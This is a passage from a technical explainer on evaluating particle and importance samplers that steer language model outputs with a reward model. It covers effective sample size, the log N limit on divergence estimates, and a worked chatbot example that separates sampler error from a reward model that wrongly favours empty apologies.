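If 1,000 draws from the chatbot's prior match the expected proportions exactly, they contain 600 curt replies, 300 polite ones, 99 rude ones and one empty apology. At λ = 2, the weights per reply are 1, 7.39, 0.135 and 403, respectively. The sum of the weights over all 1,000 draws is 3,234 and the sum of their squares is about 179,700, so the ESS is 58.

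About 37 per cent of such batches contain no empty apology. If a curt reply replaces the apology, the sums of the weights and of their squares become 2,831 and 16,982. The ESS rises to 472, eight times its previous value, even though the batch now misses an eighth of the product distribution's probability.

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces such problems to the approximations behind the formula. The quantity it approximates compares the variance of an estimate from weighted draws with that of an estimate from direct draws. This quantity depends on the feature one wants to estimate, but the formula uses only the weights. Its value can't fall below 1 even if the estimate is worthless, and it returns to N after resampling even if all N particles are copies of one output. Anyone using a particle sampler should therefore record the value before each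 resampling step and count distinct outputs separately. Loula and colleagues resample when the value falls below a threshold such as N/3.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, warn against another common check, the standard error estimated from the weighted draws. In their example, each draw was 100 tosses of a fair coin, reweighted towards a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small up to a million draws, which gave a false impression of accuracy. They recommend averaging the largest weight's share of the total over many batches. An average below about 0.01 is a good sign.

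For the chatbot at λ = 2, the largest share is 0.125 in the batch with one apology and 0.003 in the batch without. The average over many batches of 1,000 is about 0.075, so the check gives a warning. It works here because most batches contain at least one apology. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a counterexample in which half of the target's probability lies on one output that the draws almost never include. When the draws miss that output, all the observed weights are equal and the check gives no warning.

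### The log N limit

The weighted draws also give an estimate of the product's KL divergence from the prior. Let W = w/Σw be the normalised weights. The prior gives each draw a share of 1/N, so the estimate is

Σ W log( W / (1/N) ) = log N − H(W),

where H(W) is the entropy of the normalised weights. Entropy can't be negative, so the estimate can't exceed log N. For 1,000 draws the ceiling is 6.9 nats, and the estimate reaches it only when one draw has all the weight. The formula λE_λ[r] − log Z has the same ceiling if both terms come from these draws, because it gives the same number.

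At λ = 4, the earlier chatbot with bell-shaped rewards is 8 nats from its prior, so no batch of 1,000 can show the full shift. The estimate can also be far below the ceiling. In the complaints example at λ = 3, a batch with no apologies gives an estimate of 0.83 nats, while the true value is 3.49. In the earlier one-in-a-million example at λ = 0.8, the product is 12.1 nats from the prior, but a batch of 1,000 almost always has equal weights, which give an ESS of 1,000 and an estimated divergence of zero.

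A better formula can't remove this limit without further assumptions. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) considers methods that guarantee, with high confidence and for every possible prior, that the true divergence is at least a stated value. Even if such a method knows the product completely, it can rarely guarantee a value above log N from N draws from the prior. The proof compares the prior with a mixture in which each draw comes from the product with probability 1/N and otherwise from the prior. The product's divergence from this mixture is at most log N nats. But N draws from the mixture have at least a one-in-four chance of all coming from the prior, so the method can't reliably distinguish the mixture from the prior.

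Chatterjee and Diaconis prove the earlier rule, that importance sampling needs about e^KL draws, for products whose outputs mostly have similar log-weights. Without that condition, the rule can be badly wrong. For the chatbot at λ = 3, the rule gives 33 draws. Empty apologies make up 55 per cent of the product, but 33 draws have only a 3 per cent chance of including one.

### Using outputs from the steered model

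The log N limit applies to weighted draws from the prior. Outputs from the steered model can reveal much larger shifts. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) suggests reducing the divergence to cover in one step by passing through intermediate distributions, and a sweep over λ provides these. Since the derivative of log Z is the average reward,

KL(q_λ‖p) = λE_λ[r] − (the area under the curve of average reward from 0 to λ).

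For normally distributed rewards with variance 1, the average reward at strength λ is λ above the prior's. At λ = 4 the formula gives 16 − 8 = 8 nats, which is correct. For the complaints chatbot, linear interpolation between the table's five average rewards gives 3.44 nats at λ = 3, close to the exact 3.49. The method needs only average rewards, so it also works for image models. But it assumes that the sampler draws from the product at every strength, so the sampler has to be tested separately first.

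### Estimating the distance from the product

The distance from the product with the actual scorer measures sampler error. Rearranging the earlier identity for the reward form gives

log Z − KL(m‖q) = λE_m[r] − KL(m‖p).

When m(x) is known, a program can estimate the right-hand side from the sampler's outputs. As in the earlier comparison of samplers, a higher value means a smaller divergence.

When the sampler uses particles, the probability of the output also depends on the particles it did not return. Loula and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound on the same quantity. They run the sampler many times, take the logarithm of the average particle weight at the end of each run, and average these logarithms. If Z is known, subtracting this average from log Z gives an upper bound on the divergence from the product.

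The upper bound on the divergence can be loose. In the three-digit example with two masked particles, the bound is 0.029 nats and the true divergence is 0.015 nats. The gap shrinks as the number of particles grows, so part of an apparent improvement from adding particles may come from a tighter bound.

When a check is strict, all the particles in a run may fail, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Loula and colleagues repeat such runs until one succeeds, then add the logarithm of the success rate to the estimate. In rejection sampling, for example, a draw that passes the check has weight 1, whose logarithm is 0, and the success rate is Z. The estimate is therefore log Z, which correctly implies a divergence of zero.

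### A procedure for separating the causes

1. Run the sampler on a problem small enough to list every output, and compare the results with the exact product.
2. On the real problem, keep the scorer and λ fixed and raise the number of particles. Any systematic change in the outputs points to sampler error.
3. Keep the sampler fixed, vary λ, and have people or an independently built scorer judge the outputs. If the steering reward keeps rising while their ratings level off or fall, suspect scorer error.
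4. Correct the mistakes that the judges find, and recompute the product. Its difference from the prior is the intended shift.

The three-digit problem suits the first step. Ten masked particles should return 100 in about 35 per cent of runs, and this share should approach a third as the number of particles grows. If the share converges to a different value, the program probably has a bug, such as a weight applied twice. The scorer need not be sensible for this test, because the sampler should draw from the product whatever the scorer is.

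Loula and colleagues' results for different numbers of particles illustrate the second step. The table gives the scores of their full method. For the Python task, they used a smaller model here than in their main results.

| Task | 5 particles | 10 particles | 50 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 0.319 | 0.419 | 0.611 |
| Molecules | 0.552 | 0.577 | 0.569 |
| Python | 0.224 | 0.285 | 0.292 |
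| Queries | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.622 |

On the goals task, accuracy was still rising at 50 particles, so sampler error was probably limiting it. Accuracy on database queries hardly changed with more particles, so the remaining wrong queries are more likely to come from the prior, or from a scorer that checks only whether each column belongs to the right table.

Generating more images doesn't remove the bias of guidance without weights, so developers need a different comparison. They can compare its output with that of a weighted particle sampler, or test it on a Gaussian prior whose product with the scorer has a known formula. If guidance is causing the distortion, correction weights or reward damping may help.

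### Working through the chatbot

Suppose the company uses λ = 2 and importance sampling with ten draws from the prior. People approve of 78 per cent of the replies, up from 58 per cent for the unsteered chatbot. The company then raises the number of particles:

| Particles | Empty apologies | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9% | 78% |
| 100 | 5.7% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 11.2% | 73% |
| Exact product | 12.5% | 72% |

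The change down the table comes from sampler error, which in this case was helping. Ten draws rarely include an empty apology, so the small sampler rarely returns one, even though the reward model mistakenly scores them highly. If the company had switched to 1,000 particles without changing λ, the chatbot would have become worse.

A real company wouldn't know the last row, but it could score and reweight 100,000 draws from the prior, which would contain about 100 empty apologies. Its judges would notice the apologies in the larger runs. If the company then gave them the correct reward of −1 and recomputed the product, approval would rise to 81 per cent.

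The company can now explain the rise in approval from 58 to 78 per cent. The intended shift adds 23 points, scorer error subtracts 9 and sampler error adds 6. These effects sum to the total change because approval is an average.

The contributions depend on one another, however. With the corrected rewards, ten particles give 79 per cent approval, 2 points below the exact product, whereas the same sampler gains 6 points with the faulty scorer. The company should therefore test the number of particles again after correcting the scorer.

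### Choosing a strength

If the company can't correct the reward model, it can limit λ. Suppose its sampler has enough particles to match the exact product closely, and people rate 200 replies at each value of λ. Approval is 71 per cent at λ = 1, 74 at λ = 1.5 and 72 at λ = 2, each with a standard error of about 3 points, so the company can't tell which of the three is best. Approval is only 44 per cent at λ = 3, so it can clearly rule that value out.

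A cautious rule is to choose the lowest strength whose rating is statistically indistinguishable from the best, which here is λ = 1. This lowers approval by about 3 points but reduces the share of empty apologies from 4.4 to 1.4 per cent. With 2,000 ratings at each strength, the standard error would fall to about 1 point, and the company could make a better case for λ = 1.5. Either way, it should rate a fresh set of replies at the chosen strength, because the winner's curse applies here too.

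HedgeTune automates a similar search for best-of-n and its variants. Calibration fixes and ensembles may reduce scorer error and so allow a higher strength, but the company would then have to repeat the sweep.

### Where the procedure fails

The third step relies on judges who don't make the same mistakes as the scorer. Suppose the company replaces the people with a second reward model trained on the same comparisons. If annotators liked courteous replies and didn't check whether they answered the complaint, both models may give empty apologies a reward of 3. At λ = 3 the second model's average reward would also be 2.06, so no gap would appear. A different architecture wouldn't help if the mistake came from the data. People can make the same mistake if they rate replies without seeing the complaints.

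The second step can fail when some kinds of output are rare. In the one-in-a-million example at λ = 0.8, the results look stable with 10, 100 or 1,000 draws from the prior, although garbled outputs make up 90 per cent of the exact product. Stable results therefore show only that the sampler found nothing new at the sizes tested. The sampler can also miss a good kind of output in this way, and the people who rate the outputs can't notice that it is missing.

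A sampler is unlikely to miss such outputs in the small problem from the first step, so it can pass that test and still miss most of the product distribution on texts of several hundred tokens. Developers can make the test harder by planting a rare, high-scoring output in the small problem and checking how many particles the sampler needs to find it. This gives them a detection limit for outputs of known rarity, but they still have to guess how rare the important outputs are in the real problem.
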